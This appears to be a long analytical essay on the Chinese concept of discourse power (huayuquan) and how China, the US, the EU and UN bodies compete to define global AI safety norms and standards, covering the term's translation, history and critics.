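# Discourse power and the contest over who defines global AI safety norms

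## How rules for AI are made, and China's place in the process

Governments, United Nations bodies, standards committees, scientists and companies each write parts of the world's rules for artificial intelligence (AI). These parts overlap, and no single legislature or treaty sets them all. AI safety norms are the rules that deal with serious harm. They cover what makes a model dangerous, which tests a developer should run before releasing it, and which decisions must be left to humans. Many Chinese analysts understand the making of these norms in terms of discourse power (*huayuquan*, 话语权), which means the right to speak and the power to make others accept one's terms, definitions and agenda.

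Many of these analysts hold that Western governments and companies gain power over other states by defining AI safety. Judging that claim fairly requires asking whether China also gains such power from the norms it writes.

### Norm, standard and law

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should act, whether or not any law requires it. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. No court can enforce that statement, and it provides for no inspections. Even so, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the United States and China had reached.

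A technical standard is a written specification of how to meet or measure a requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, which approved its first standard in 2026. Such standards are voluntary, but they gain force when a law refers to them, as the EU AI Act does. The Act imposes duties on AI systems according to their risk and fines companies that ignore these duties. For example, it requires a company to manage a product's risks, and the standard specifies what that involves. If the European Commission has officially listed the standard, the Act presumes that a company following it has met the matching duty. Much of the law's practical content therefore comes from a little-known committee of engineers and company representatives.

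Definitions move between these three kinds of text. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, has no legal force. It sorts risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed meeting of policy experts in July 2026. Participants said that these categories now appear in Chinese AI law and drive later work on tracking risks. California's SB 53, a state law on the most advanced models, also draws on the report in its rules for reporting incidents. The remarks about China are anonymous and the summary does not name the Chinese statute, so they should be treated only as informed testimony. But it is easy to see how the categories spread. Scientists need them to organise a literature review, and legislators borrow them because they are already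 available. Regulators then collect reports under those categories, and companies build their internal systems to fit the forms. By then, switching to different categories, even better ones, would be expensive.

In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a Fudan University report on trends in global AI governance, Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a strategy by which states seek a first-mover advantage in institutions. A state first fixes its evaluation systems, compliance templates and risk categories at home, then promotes them abroad and draws other countries into its own ecosystem. The report attributes this strategy to both China and the United States, which is more even-handed than outsiders might expect from a Chinese university.

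### The venues

In the first issue of a journal from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), the analyst Li Yan counts more than 50 initiatives on AI governance. Far fewer matter for the dispute over safety norms. These are the main ones, with 2026 dates as Tanner and colleagues give them and the date of the next AI summit from Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026):

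| Venue | Main dates | What it produces | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act in force since August 2024; transparency rules since 2 August 2026; high-risk duties 16 months later than first planned | Binding law | No vote, but Chinese firms selling in the EU must comply |
| AI summits | Bletchley Park, November 2023; Seoul, May 2024; Paris, February 2025; New Delhi, February 2026; Geneva, June 2027 | Voluntary declarations | Takes part; signed the Bletchley declaration |
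| G7 | Hiroshima AI Process since 2023; Évian summit, 15–17 June 2026 | Codes of conduct, a reporting framework for companies | Not a member, nor among the partner countries at Évian |
| UN scientific panel | First report, July 2026 | Evidence, without policy recommendations | Belongs to the General Assembly, which created the panel |
| UN Global Dialogue | Geneva, 6–7 July 2026; New York, May 2027 | Discussion among all 193 member states | Full participant |
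| Standards bodies | Continuous work | Technical specifications | Member of the worldwide bodies (ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU); outside CEN and CENELEC |

China has no vote in the EU, the only one of these venues that makes binding law, or in the G7, which wrote early codes of conduct for AI developers. It has a full seat at the Global Dialogue, but that forum is weak. Participants in the July meeting pointed out that the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session, and the United States sent a working-level official to the first. The scientific panel has a three-year remit and 40 members from every UN region. Its co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they believed advice would politicise its evidence. That may make it easier for governments to adopt the panel's categories, since they can do so without appearing to accept anyone's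 policy.

The venues also differ on the purpose of AI governance. Before the Geneva session, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions; most other groups put safety first. In Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, likewise asks all parties to focus on capacity-building and to uphold the UN as the "main channel". The summits have moved in a similar direction since Bletchley. Yao and colleagues note that the Paris and New Delhi summits focused less on safety than on development, innovation and investment.

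China is also a full member of the G20, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes as outside the UN system.

Washington and Beijing also talk directly. A first round in Geneva in May 2024 led to no lasting channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported in September that the two had agreed on an AI dialogue and a line of communication for incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead called it a dialogue on "superintelligence", which is the Trump administration's preferred term for the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

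### Who speaks in China, and with what weight

The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) gives a rule from Alice Miller, a scholar of Chinese elite politics and former CIA analyst, that the authority of a comment depends on its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. Foreign reports often overlook this and say that "China" has warned, rejected or proposed something when the speaker was a newspaper columnist.

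Speeches by Xi and other top leaders carry the most authority, but they tend to be general. The ministries and agencies below them have very different powers. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the filing system that generative AI services must pass through. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, the National Development and Reform Commission handles planning, and the science ministry handles research funding. Foreigners mostly hear from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which Asia Society judges to lack the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the others. Ambassador Jia's speech is therefore good evidence of China's diplomatic line but a poor guide to what the Cyberspace Administration will require of developers.

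Asia Society also finds that no Chinese body yet has both the skill to evaluate frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) and authority over them, and says much the same of the United States. The closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee, TC260, issued in September 2025 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. It covers misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control, and grades risks by level.

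CICIR, where Li Yan directs the institute for technology and cyber security, is one of the best-known state-linked institutes. Foreign specialists generally regard it as part of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Another, the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), answers to the city's government. Analysts at these institutes know what officials worry about, and officials read their work, but a signed article gives the author's own views. An institute's government ties also don't predict what its staff will argue. Li Yan's article, for example, calls for "scientifically defined" risk thresholds and safety red lines, and for small, practical cooperation that could later advance larger mechanisms.

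University centres have somewhat more room, though they are not independent in the Western sense. Fudan's centre acknowledges strong support from the Shanghai government and wants its journal to advance a Chinese approach to AI governance. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has held unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution on AI and national security since October 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says the talks could explore new issues before governments had fully developed their positions. Scholars also influence the state. The foreign ministry relies on Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, whose founding dean, Xue Lan, chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. So readers can rarely tell from the text alone whether officials will adopt a Tsinghua scholar's proposal or ignore it.

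The Fudan report by Yao and colleagues contains two versions of the same paragraph on American policy. The first refers to a "blockade" and to "de-Sinicised" technology circles, while the second has the same structure but uses "management" and "self-reliant" instead. The most likely explanation is that an editor softened the passage and forgot to delete the original. This suggests that such centres choose their words carefully, and that the published wording of an academic report can be milder than its first draft, or perhaps in other cases harsher.

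State media need the most careful reading, because outlets under the same party differ widely in authority. An editorial in the *People's Daily* represents the paper and, through it, the party's Central Committee. The *Global Times* is a mass-market subsidiary of that paper, and Miller judges that nothing in it is authoritative "in any meaningful sense", because it is a commercial outlet and does not represent its parent. Its editorials tend to take a combative tone that a ministry may be trying to avoid. 88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports* gives an example from Hillary Clinton's 2012 visit to Beijing as Secretary of State, when a *Global Times* editorial attacked her while the vice foreign minister, Cui Tiankai, spoke in softer terms. The editorial was a poor guide to the ministry's view, and it is no better as a guide to the views of scholars, who publish under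 their own names.

The *Global Times* is still a useful source. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist quoted by The China Project, treats such commentary as a sign of domestic pressure that the government allows, and as a guide to the limits of acceptable debate. The paper also carries ordinary news. Its article *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) relayed a Commerce Ministry spokesperson's account of the first AI talks under China-US trade consultations. That statement had the ministry's authority regardless of which paper printed it.

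The independence and motives of scientists are harder to judge. Several of the most prominent run state-backed laboratories, including Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that such scientists avoid contradicting party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but have considerable leeway where the leadership has not settled its view. Some may also talk about safety to look farsighted. There is little reason to think they do so mainly to reassure foreigners, since most of the statements Logogram examines are in Chinese, and many are speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Huang even signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Scientists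 can also have a commercial interest in safety. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, another early voice on the subject, is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

Chinese companies can sound more like their American competitors than like their own government when they talk about AI. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise heard Chinese firms talk about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence much as US firms do, while state policy stressed domestic adoption and openness to foreign partners. The participants also suggested that China has helped other countries build AI capacity more through its firms' open-source models than through diplomatic commitments. Foreign governments may therefore learn more about what China offers them from a company's decision about releasing a model than from an ambassador's speech, even though the company has no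 authority to speak for the state.

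## What discourse power means

Discourse power (*huayuquan*) combines the right to speak with what Murphy, in *Huayuquan 话语权*, describes as the power to lead a debate or set the limits of what people can acceptably say in it. An ambassador who speaks with the full authority of a state has the right to speak, but lacks this power if nobody abroad adopts the ambassador's words.

Chinese definitions mostly concern this power. Rolland (2020) collects several in *China's Vision for a New World Order*, written for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American institute. Under Zhang Zhongjun's 2012 definition, a country with discourse power voices ideas that others respect and recognise, and so changes how they think and behave without violence or coercion. Wang Jiangyu requires only that other states not oppose the country's values and aims.

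A workable definition follows from these. A state, company or institution has discourse power when others adopt its terms, definitions or agenda partly because of its position and without it forcing them to. If position didn't have to play a part, every convincing argument would count as power, and if force were allowed, the term would also cover sanctions and invasions.

In *China's Rise and Its Discursive Power Strategy* (2016), Zhao Kejin, a scholar of diplomacy at Tsinghua University, argues that discourse power comes from three things together. The first is "power facts", meaning a real position from which a country can uphold or upset an order. The second is shared rules, above all rules about who gets which resources. The third is social practice, the everyday use that turns a written rule into the way things are done. On this account, a country would fail to gain discourse power if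 it had a huge market but no rules to offer, or good rules that nobody applied.

Zhao also criticizes five views common in China. Scholars of Marxism tend to treat discourse power as a right that capitalist countries withhold, while many scholars of international relations think it grows with national strength. Others attribute it to culture, diplomatic skill or control of the media. According to Zhao, the leadership describes the idea vaguely, and the diplomatic and propaganda departments understand it differently, which confuses foreigners. Two Chinese texts may therefore use the term differently. Definitions also vary among foreign scholars. In the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy talk *China's Discourse Power Diplomatic Visibilities and Capabilities*, Dylan Loh uses the term to mean the capacity to state policy positions with authority, which a diplomat could have even if no listener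 agreed.

The term is also used well outside diplomacy. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022), a reference entry from a Stanford University project, cites a vice president of the car maker Geely, who says that Chinese firms will gain discourse power only when they master key technologies. A project manager at an aircraft maintenance company says he "earned the right to speak" by inventing a way to renovate cabins. Academics say that better journals would bring "academic discourse power". Murphy describes anxiety about commodity markets, where many Chinese analysts feel that China has little say even though it is the largest buyer of goods from soya beans to copper.

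Institutional discourse power (*zhiduxing huayuquan*, 制度性话语权) is the most important kind for AI rules. A state holds it through the rules, posts and procedures of international bodies. A country that chairs a committee or writes its first draft has some of it, even if the country's films and newspapers have little appeal abroad. It is also the easiest kind to observe, because anyone can count votes, posts and accepted drafts.

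### A right or a power

The character *quan* (权) can stand for either 权利 (a right) or 权力 (power), which are both pronounced *quanli*. *Huayuquan* contains only the character they share, so readers cannot tell from the word alone which meaning a writer intends.

Translating *huayuquan* as "right" or "power" changes what a speaker is claiming. Suppose a Chinese official writes that China must raise its *huayuquan* in AI standards. If the word means a right, the official is complaining that committees do not listen to Chinese engineers, and a fair hearing would settle the matter. If it means power, the official wants the committees to adopt Chinese drafts, and a fair hearing would not be enough if they rejected those drafts. English readers usually see only the meaning the translator chose, and that choice can mislead. *China's International Right to Speak* (Mattis, 2012) uses "right" in its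 title, but it reported a worry about China's weak influence over how others frame its rise.

Li Kaisheng, of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, argued in the Xinmin Evening News (2021) that "discourse power" is a misreading of China's position. Li wrote that power, in politics, implies that one party stands above another. In Li's view, China objects to Western dominance of discourse and should not seek an Eastern version of it. Li argued that China needs an equal right to express itself, because it has not yet found language that explains its own practice to outsiders and because Western media, although open in form, shut out its views on subjects such as Xinjiang. Li also warned that the "power" translation is poorly received abroad.

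Zhang Zhizhou of Beijing Foreign Studies University holds the opposite view. In a 2009 article that Rolland cites, Zhang called it "obviously inaccurate" to equate *huayuquan* with having a say, arguing that its essence is power. In 2017, Zhang wrote in the Central Party School's newspaper that China already has the right and the channels to express itself but lacks the power.

Zhang and Li disagree partly about facts, and the answer depends on the venue. At the UN and in the worldwide standards bodies, Zhang is right that what China may lack is influence. Li's language of unequal voice, though it was about the media, fits better in the G7 and the OECD because China belongs to neither. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries, but others have copied its AI principles.

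Officials tend to treat discourse power as a power rather than a right, even when they talk of fairness. In 2010 Lu Wei, who later ran the Cyberspace Administration of China, defined national discourse power as the influence of a country's speech in the world, and then said that China should ensure equal discourse power for every country. Equal influence is a stranger goal than an equal right to speak, since influence depends on how others respond. According to Chen's entry *Discourse Power* in the China Media Project's dictionary, Xi Jinping told the Politburo in May 2021 that China needed discourse power that "matches our comprehensive national power and international status". Unlike a right, the share of influence Xi described depends on a country's strength, so a small, poor state would be due very little.

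Ordinary usage supports the same reading. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Discursive Power* finds that dictionaries and academic writing on world affairs emphasize influence and control, rather than freedoms or entitlements, when they explain the term. A commenter on Language Log's *Freedom of speech vs. speaking rights* (2016) makes much the same point about *fayanquan* (发言权), an everyday word for standing to comment on something.

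"Power" is therefore the better translation in most international contexts. The grievance about unequal influence is still real, and it often appears in the same document as the ambition for power. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes a Chinese white paper that calls for the Global South to have more influence over global rules, and interprets it as a call to redistribute power. The grievance and the ambition are hard to separate because correcting unequal influence means giving someone more of it.

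### Where the idea came from

Chinese writers often credit the idea of discourse power to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how institutions such as clinics and prisons settle what counts as knowledge and who may speak as an expert. In his work, power runs through everyday practices and nobody owns it. Zhao Qing, in a Fudan University commentary on Chinese discourse and narrative, shortens this to "discourse is power" and then quotes a claim that whoever masters discourse leads the world order. That claim, which is not Foucault's, treats power as something a government can hold, lose or build. Chen Shuguang, a professor at the Central Party School whom Rolland quotes, calls discourse power "national heavy machinery". Denisov (2020), in *The Concept of "Discursive Power" and the Transformation of Chinese Foreign Policy*, likewise concludes that Chinese theorists substantially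 changed what they took from Foucault.

The link to Antonio Gramsci is looser. Gramsci, an Italian communist, held that a ruling class governs by consent as well as by force, and wins that consent through schools, churches and newspapers. Some Chinese writers reason in the same way. Zhang Guozuo, who directed China's national planning office for philosophy and social sciences, argued in 2009 that the Soviet Union fell after its rulers lost their *huayuquan*, because no one then spoke for the regime or defended it. In Gramsci's terms, the regime had lost consent. But the Center for Strategic Translation points to a Chinese source, Mao, who followed Marx and Lenin in denying that any neutral space for debate existed and in tying every idea to the class interest of whoever proposed it. Party education had therefore already taught Foucault's Chinese readers to ask whose interests an idea served.

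DigiChina dates the word's first academic uses to the late 1990s and its rapid growth to 2004–2010. Chen found it in a *People's Daily* commentary from 2000 complaining that Western wealth had put Asian art at a disadvantage, and in a Xinhua report from 2003 urging car makers to do their own research. Early press uses like these had little to do with grand strategy. The political scientist Wang Hung-jen, whose survey DigiChina summarises, found that Chinese scholars who used the word in 2004 and 2005 were mostly discussing their country's entry into international society. By 2007 and 2008 they were writing about soft power and a positive national image, which Wang took as a wish for equality with the United States.

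Discourse power became an urgent concern in 2008, when foreign criticism followed the unrest in Tibet and the incidents along the Olympic torch relay. Chinese officials and communications scholars increasingly treated that criticism as a symptom of weak discourse power. The earliest party document in which DigiChina found the term dates from 2011, when a Central Committee meeting listed discourse power among the ways to promote Chinese culture abroad.

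Both Rolland and Eto (2017), in *China's Quest for Huayu Quan*, treat 2013 as the turning point. In August that year Xi told a conference on propaganda and ideology to strengthen China's international discourse power. He also applied the term domestically, asking the party to keep firm hold of leadership, control and discourse power in ideological work. In November the Central Committee called for a "system of discourse" aimed at the outside world. Scholars responded with more research on *huayuquan*, and Rolland cites a count of 51 papers in 2013, 86 in 2014 and more than 100 in each year after that. The party and the state also put large sums into such research, as Eto notes, so the count reflects official demand as well as scholarly interest.

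The emphasis changed again in October 2015, when the Central Committee called for more "institutional discourse power in global economic governance". Most earlier official texts had concerned culture and communication, or how to "tell China's story well", but this one concerned seats and rules in global economic institutions. In May 2016 Xi gave China's social scientists the task of creating concepts that foreigners would easily understand and accept, and that could guide research and debate abroad.

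Zhao thinks the usual explanation, that a rising state naturally wants more say, misses an older habit. The Chinese Communist Party had insisted on its own theory almost from its founding in 1921, and around 1960 Mao said that the communists of every country must write new books and have their own theorists. This habit can explain why the party adopted the term so readily, but not why it did so around 2011. Zhao answers that Deng Xiaoping's policy of keeping a low profile suppressed the habit from the late 1970s, but explaining why it returned still requires China's growing strength.

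### Soft power, propaganda and other neighbours

Discourse power overlaps heavily with soft power, which Joseph Nye, the American political scientist who coined the term, defined as the ability to shape what others want through attraction. Elsa Kania, writing for CCP Watch (2018), offers "soft power with Chinese characteristics" as a first approximation to *huayuquan*, and a *People's Daily* article of 2021 classes it as a form of soft power. But people can admire a country without adopting its account of anything. In 2008 Beijing was about to host the Olympics, a major source of attraction, and still could not stop foreign reporters from covering the torch relay as a story about Tibet. Zhao argues more generally that knowledge of a country's culture becomes discourse power only when diplomacy, trade and other channels convert it.

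Propaganda is an activity, whereas discourse power is a result that propaganda may or may not achieve. The United States launched an Arabic television channel, Alhurra, in 2004, after the invasion of Iraq. The *People's Daily* took the launch as proof that Washington monopolised much of the world's news discourse. Zhao draws the opposite lesson, because American broadcasting to the Middle East grew considerably after 2001 and anti-American feeling grew with it. Rolland, however, warns against dismissing China's efforts as "mere propaganda", since they aim to change the norms on which institutions rest.

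Agenda-setting means deciding what others discuss. Zhang Ji and Fang Jiongsheng (2018), in a study of Chinese foreign-policy think tanks, count it as one of three ways a think tank can raise its international discourse power, along with influencing decisions at home and in foreign capitals. A government can put an item on the agenda and still have to discuss it in terms set by others. In 2020 Xi tried to set the G20's agenda by proposing special meetings to put the group's AI principles into practice, but those principles drew on a recommendation of the OECD, to which China does not belong.

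Ian Manners introduced the European term "normative power" in 2002 to describe the EU's ability to shape what counts as normal in world politics. His main example was the campaign against the death penalty. The EU requires candidates for membership to abolish capital punishment and argues for abolition elsewhere, with no obvious commercial gain. An analyst of discourse power would ask who benefits from the campaign. That question reveals little here, but it would reveal more about European environmental standards, which can favour firms that already meet them. Both terms describe the spread of norms, but "normative power" implies some sincerity on the part of whoever promotes them, while *huayuquan* does not presume any.

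Hegemony (*baquan*, 霸权) is always a term of blame in Chinese politics. Leksyutina (2023), in *The Concept of International Discourse Power in China's Foreign Policy Ideology*, reports Beijing's view that Western "discourse hegemony" holds back China's development. In principle, several countries can have discourse power at once, whereas a hegemon leaves the others no real alternative. In practice, the choice of word often depends on who holds the power. Chen Shuguang, for example, wants China to break the West's discourse hegemony but looks forward to an "era of multipolarity led by China". Li Kaisheng is more consistent and rejects dominance by either side.

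### Hard cases

In 2016 Wang Xiujun, then deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration, told the standards committee TC260 that "whoever sets standards has discourse power". This does not distinguish between using discourse power to set a standard and gaining it by setting one. If a committee adopts a specification because it works better than its rivals, and would have accepted the same text from anyone, the sponsor succeeded through persuasion rather than its position. Position can still matter earlier, when some countries can afford to send engineers to every meeting and others cannot, or when somebody decides which tests define "better". After adoption, the sponsor's own firms already build to the new standard while competitors must redesign their products, and the sponsor will probably have a strong say in the next version. A sponsor that wins on merit can therefore gain discourse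 power without having used any.

Terms also spread without a sponsor, as "soft power" did. A Harvard professor coined the phrase, Chinese scholars read about it, and President Hu Jintao used it in his 2007 report to the party congress. Judged by results alone, this was a success for American discourse power, since the ruling party of a rival state adopted an American concept to describe what it lacked. But nobody in Washington planned it, and Hu used the concept to compete with the West. The case counts as discourse power only in a weak sense, in that the standing of American universities made the phrase easy to find and respectable to use. It does not support a claim about strategy, which needs evidence that someone intended the result.

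The term *huayuquan* itself spread in a similar way, except that it began in China. Scholars used it for a decade or more before the party put it into a document, so the state adopted the term from others despite its control over language.

Weak states can have discourse power too, which is hard to explain if it depends only on material strength. In 1967 the ambassador of Malta, which had been independent for three years, asked the UN General Assembly to treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. The Assembly adopted the phrase in 1970, and the Law of the Sea Convention included it in 1982. Zhang Kangle (2022), in a study of international law as a route to discourse power, cites the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China proposed with India and Burma in 1954, when all three were poor. Zhao offers the example of the Vatican, which in his view has more discourse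 power than Italy, which surrounds it.

Such cases show that a weak state can coin a lasting phrase if it has a platform and allies, but keeping control of the phrase's meaning is harder. Industrialised countries objected to the Convention's rules on seabed mining, and a 1994 agreement changed many of them in those countries' favour. Malta's phrase stayed in the treaty, but stronger states had a large part in deciding what it required.

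### The objection that it reduces persuasion to power

The Center for Strategic Translation observes that Chinese discussions treat human rights and similar ideals as tools of American power rather than sincere commitments. Chen Shuguang argues that Western discourse dominates because of the economic, military and other power behind it, "not its truth". If power were the whole explanation, nobody could win an argument on its merits. The theory would explain every agreement in the same way, and no evidence could count against it. It would also apply to itself, since readers would have no reason to accept Chen's claim except the power of those who make it. And it encourages people to ask who gains from an idea when they should ask whether the idea is right.

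Defenders can reply that the concept need not go so far, and that a more modest form explains which arguments get a hearing but leaves open whether they are good. Many Chinese authors accept that persuasion has its own conditions. Zhang Zhongjun's definition requires that others respect the ideas they adopt. Sun Yingchun (2018), in *Global Ethics and International Discourse Power*, argues that widely shared ethical values make a country's discourse legitimate and limit the competition. Eto concludes that the Chinese seem to realise they can gain discourse power only by offering something others can embrace, but doubts that scholars under political direction at home will produce it.

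Some evidence suggests that power alone does not persuade. Li's *Contending Narratives of the International Order* compares American and Chinese accounts of world order and their effect on Britain. China's accounts had limited influence there, which Li attributes to basic differences in political values, ideologies and systems. The study covers only Britain, a close American ally, so it cannot show how Chinese ideas fare in Africa or Southeast Asia.

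The reply succeeds, but those who use it grant that merit matters, so they have to show in each case what a country's position added. Pointing out that a Western idea prevailed and that the West was strong is not enough. In Chen's version, the success of an idea counts as proof of the power behind it, so the objection still holds against that version.

### First applications to AI

Chinese officials tied discourse power to digital technology before they applied it to AI. In 2016 Xi said the contest between major countries over cybersecurity was also "a game of discourse power". By September 2020 a trade newspaper, *China Electronics News*, was calling for a better standards system to raise China's international discourse power in AI standards.

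That article is one of the sources for *Shaping AI's Future?*, a Lancaster University paper from about the end of 2021 and an early study of China's part in global AI governance. The paper gives two reasons for China's interest. The first is domestic need, since the government had to deal with job losses, data leaks and the use of AI in weapons. The second is a desire for the power to set norms and agendas, which the paper connects with a wider wish to move from "norm-taker" to "norm-shaper", if not maker. AI looked promising because many of its norms and institutions did not yet exist, whereas the IMF and the World Bank had decades-old rules that China had struggled to change.

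The clearest example in the paper is a national standard for AI terminology that Chinese research institutes and companies drafted in 2021. The draft noted that competitors such as the United States had already submitted their own terminology. Discourse power here meant getting other people to use one's definitions. Chinese experts were also active in international standards bodies. The joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC approved a project they had proposed on a reference architecture for knowledge engineering, the branch of AI that puts expert knowledge into a form computers can use.

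Results fell short of the ambition, partly because standards bodies rejected many Chinese proposals at a very early stage for poor quality. The paper attributes the poor quality to the state's hurry to catch up, which rewarded quantity. Its evidence is a 2019 Swedish policy brief on technical standards in general, and it leaves open whether AI would be different. If the brief is right, these committees do filter proposals on merit, which is hard to reconcile with the view that standards are purely a product of power.

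The other cause was China's exclusion from the OECD, where influence over AI norms had gathered, and from the G7 and the Council of Europe. Newer groups formed partly to counter China. The United States at first opposed the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had started, but joined in 2020 partly to limit Chinese influence on standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The G20 suited China better, but it has no secretariat to carry out decisions. This part of the paper is out of date because China now has venues for influencing AI norms, though it is still outside the Western ones.

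The paper also found that most of China's new AI rules resembled Western ones. The main difference was that Chinese rules chiefly restricted companies' use of data, while Western rules restricted the state as well. If the paper is right, much of what China wanted was to help write the rules, and it disagreed with less of their content than talk of rival systems suggests.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, ten countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes without China. Writing afterwards in *China Daily*, the Chinese scholars Li and Li (2024) explain China's absence in *Can't leave China out of AI* as a deliberate decision to keep a distance from norm-setting centred on the West, and describe China as "no longer just a follower of international rules". They give no evidence that anyone had invited China to join. They end by insisting that others must not exclude China from writing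 global AI norms, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it chose to stay away.

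## The argument that safety norms are instruments of power

Li and Li's complaint in *China Daily* was about who takes part in writing AI norms. Many Chinese analysts make a further claim about the norms themselves: a rule meant to prevent harm can also hold back competitors. They usually make the case in pieces, in articles on wider subjects. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. Whoever defines a risk first shapes what later counts as compliance.
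2. The costs of compliance fall unevenly on leaders and latecomers.
3. The states and firms now defining AI risk are rivals of China.
4. A safety norm should therefore be judged by its effect on relative power as well as by its stated purpose.

Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims, but premise 4 is a recommendation, and it follows only if a state should care how strong it is compared with others. Most governments do care, so few will object to that assumption. But someone who wants only to prevent accidents could accept all three factual claims and still reject the conclusion.

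The argument also depends less on rivalry than its prominence in Chinese writing suggests. If early definitions shape compliance, and compliance costs latecomers more, then Brazil or Malaysia has reason to examine how a norm affects power no matter who wrote it. If rivals wrote the norm, they are more likely to have intended the unequal effect, and that effect matters more to the country it disadvantages.

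### Defining a risk first

Dong Ting's *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) gives the most direct support for premise 1. Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, argues that scientists can measure a nuclear weapon's blast yield and changes in the climate, but nobody can yet convince everyone whether the greatest danger from AI is mass unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligent systems. Because the evidence leaves so much open, Dong argues, defining AI risk has become "a new arena for international competition".

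In Dong's account, each definition suits whoever offers it. The American focus on "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes the big American developers both the source of the danger and necessary partners in controlling it. Europe's emphasis on ethics and trustworthiness extends its experience in regulating personal data. Dong applies the same reasoning to China, whose description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance, and to companies that choose safety benchmarks favouring their own methods.

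Comparing AI to another technology can serve as a way of defining it. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, a study of what they call the nuclear analogy trap, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) observe that academics and policymakers liken AI to nuclear technology and then conclude that the world should govern it in a similar way. Someone who likened AI to electricity instead would be unlikely to propose international inspectors. Su and Jia think the nuclear comparison is misleading because the two technologies differ in their properties and in how they affect the world.

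Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) describe a military case, the UN weapons talks of July 2022, in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a Tsinghua report on the global governance of AI security. Ten countries with little AI technology, Argentina among them, issued a road map for prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons. The United States and its allies proposed principles under which a weapon counts as "good practice" if its whole life cycle meets the relevant rules. A weapon could therefore comply with these principles and still be illegal under the proposed ban. Zhu and Su conclude that developed countries use "soft rules", meaning principles without legal force, to build their own advantage. Since they write mainly about weapons, their evidence bears only indirectly on norms for civilian frontier models.

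However, being first need not be a strategy. Zhu and Su concede that the United States has more advanced technology, more management experience and more practical use of military AI, so its armed forces write rules sooner than those of other countries, including its allies. This explanation does not remove the advantage of being first, but it weakens the inference that the United States defined the norms in order to gain that advantage.

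Early definitions can also lapse. Yao and colleagues note that President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main order on AI, and that Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes. A government that abandons its own terms within two years can hardly rely on them for lasting influence, even if some of its categories survive in other countries' laws.

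Qi Haotian of Peking University lays out a theory of AI relations between countries in *超越二元论* (2025) that helps show where premise 1 is strongest. Qi separates how serious a risk is from how easily anyone can identify it. Identifiability is closer to an objective standard, because it depends on the technology and its use, while judgements of seriousness mix facts with culture, values, institutions and power. Engineers can often find a faulty algorithm or a data leak by testing, which leaves little room for a self-serving definition. Slow social effects and unexpected interactions between AI systems are much harder to detect early. For risks of that kind, probably including loss of control, the first plausible definition is the most likely to last.

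### Who pays for compliance

The simplest reason to accept premise 2 is that many compliance costs are fixed. If a required set of safety tests costs $2 million, it adds 0.2% to the costs of a developer that spends $1 billion on training a model, but 10% to the costs of one that spends $20 million.

Chinese authors usually apply this argument to countries rather than companies. Zhang Dongdong's *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* (2024), which applies three of Xi Jinping's global initiatives to AI governance, argues that countries short of computing power, algorithms and data also have fewer resources to put into governance, and that Western countries then write standards to fit their own interests. *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (2023), a joint report from SIIS, Tsinghua and Peking University by Lu Chuanying, Tian Li and colleagues, says that developing countries can often only accept the standards of developed ones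 and gain little from the technology. Zhu and Su find a similar gap in expertise. A smaller state may be able to afford an armed drone but has less capacity to evaluate one, so it must rely more on other people's judgement of whether the weapon is safe.

The disadvantages of adopting a set of rules can also grow over time. Yao and colleagues argue that once a small or medium-sized country joins one power's ecosystem, its technical interfaces, data flows and compliance procedures tie it to that ecosystem. Their argument is about great powers in general, so it should also apply to the Malaysian projects they praise as "sovereign" AI, which run on Chinese chips or build on Chinese models. Open models reduce this dependence, though, because users can keep and modify their own copies.

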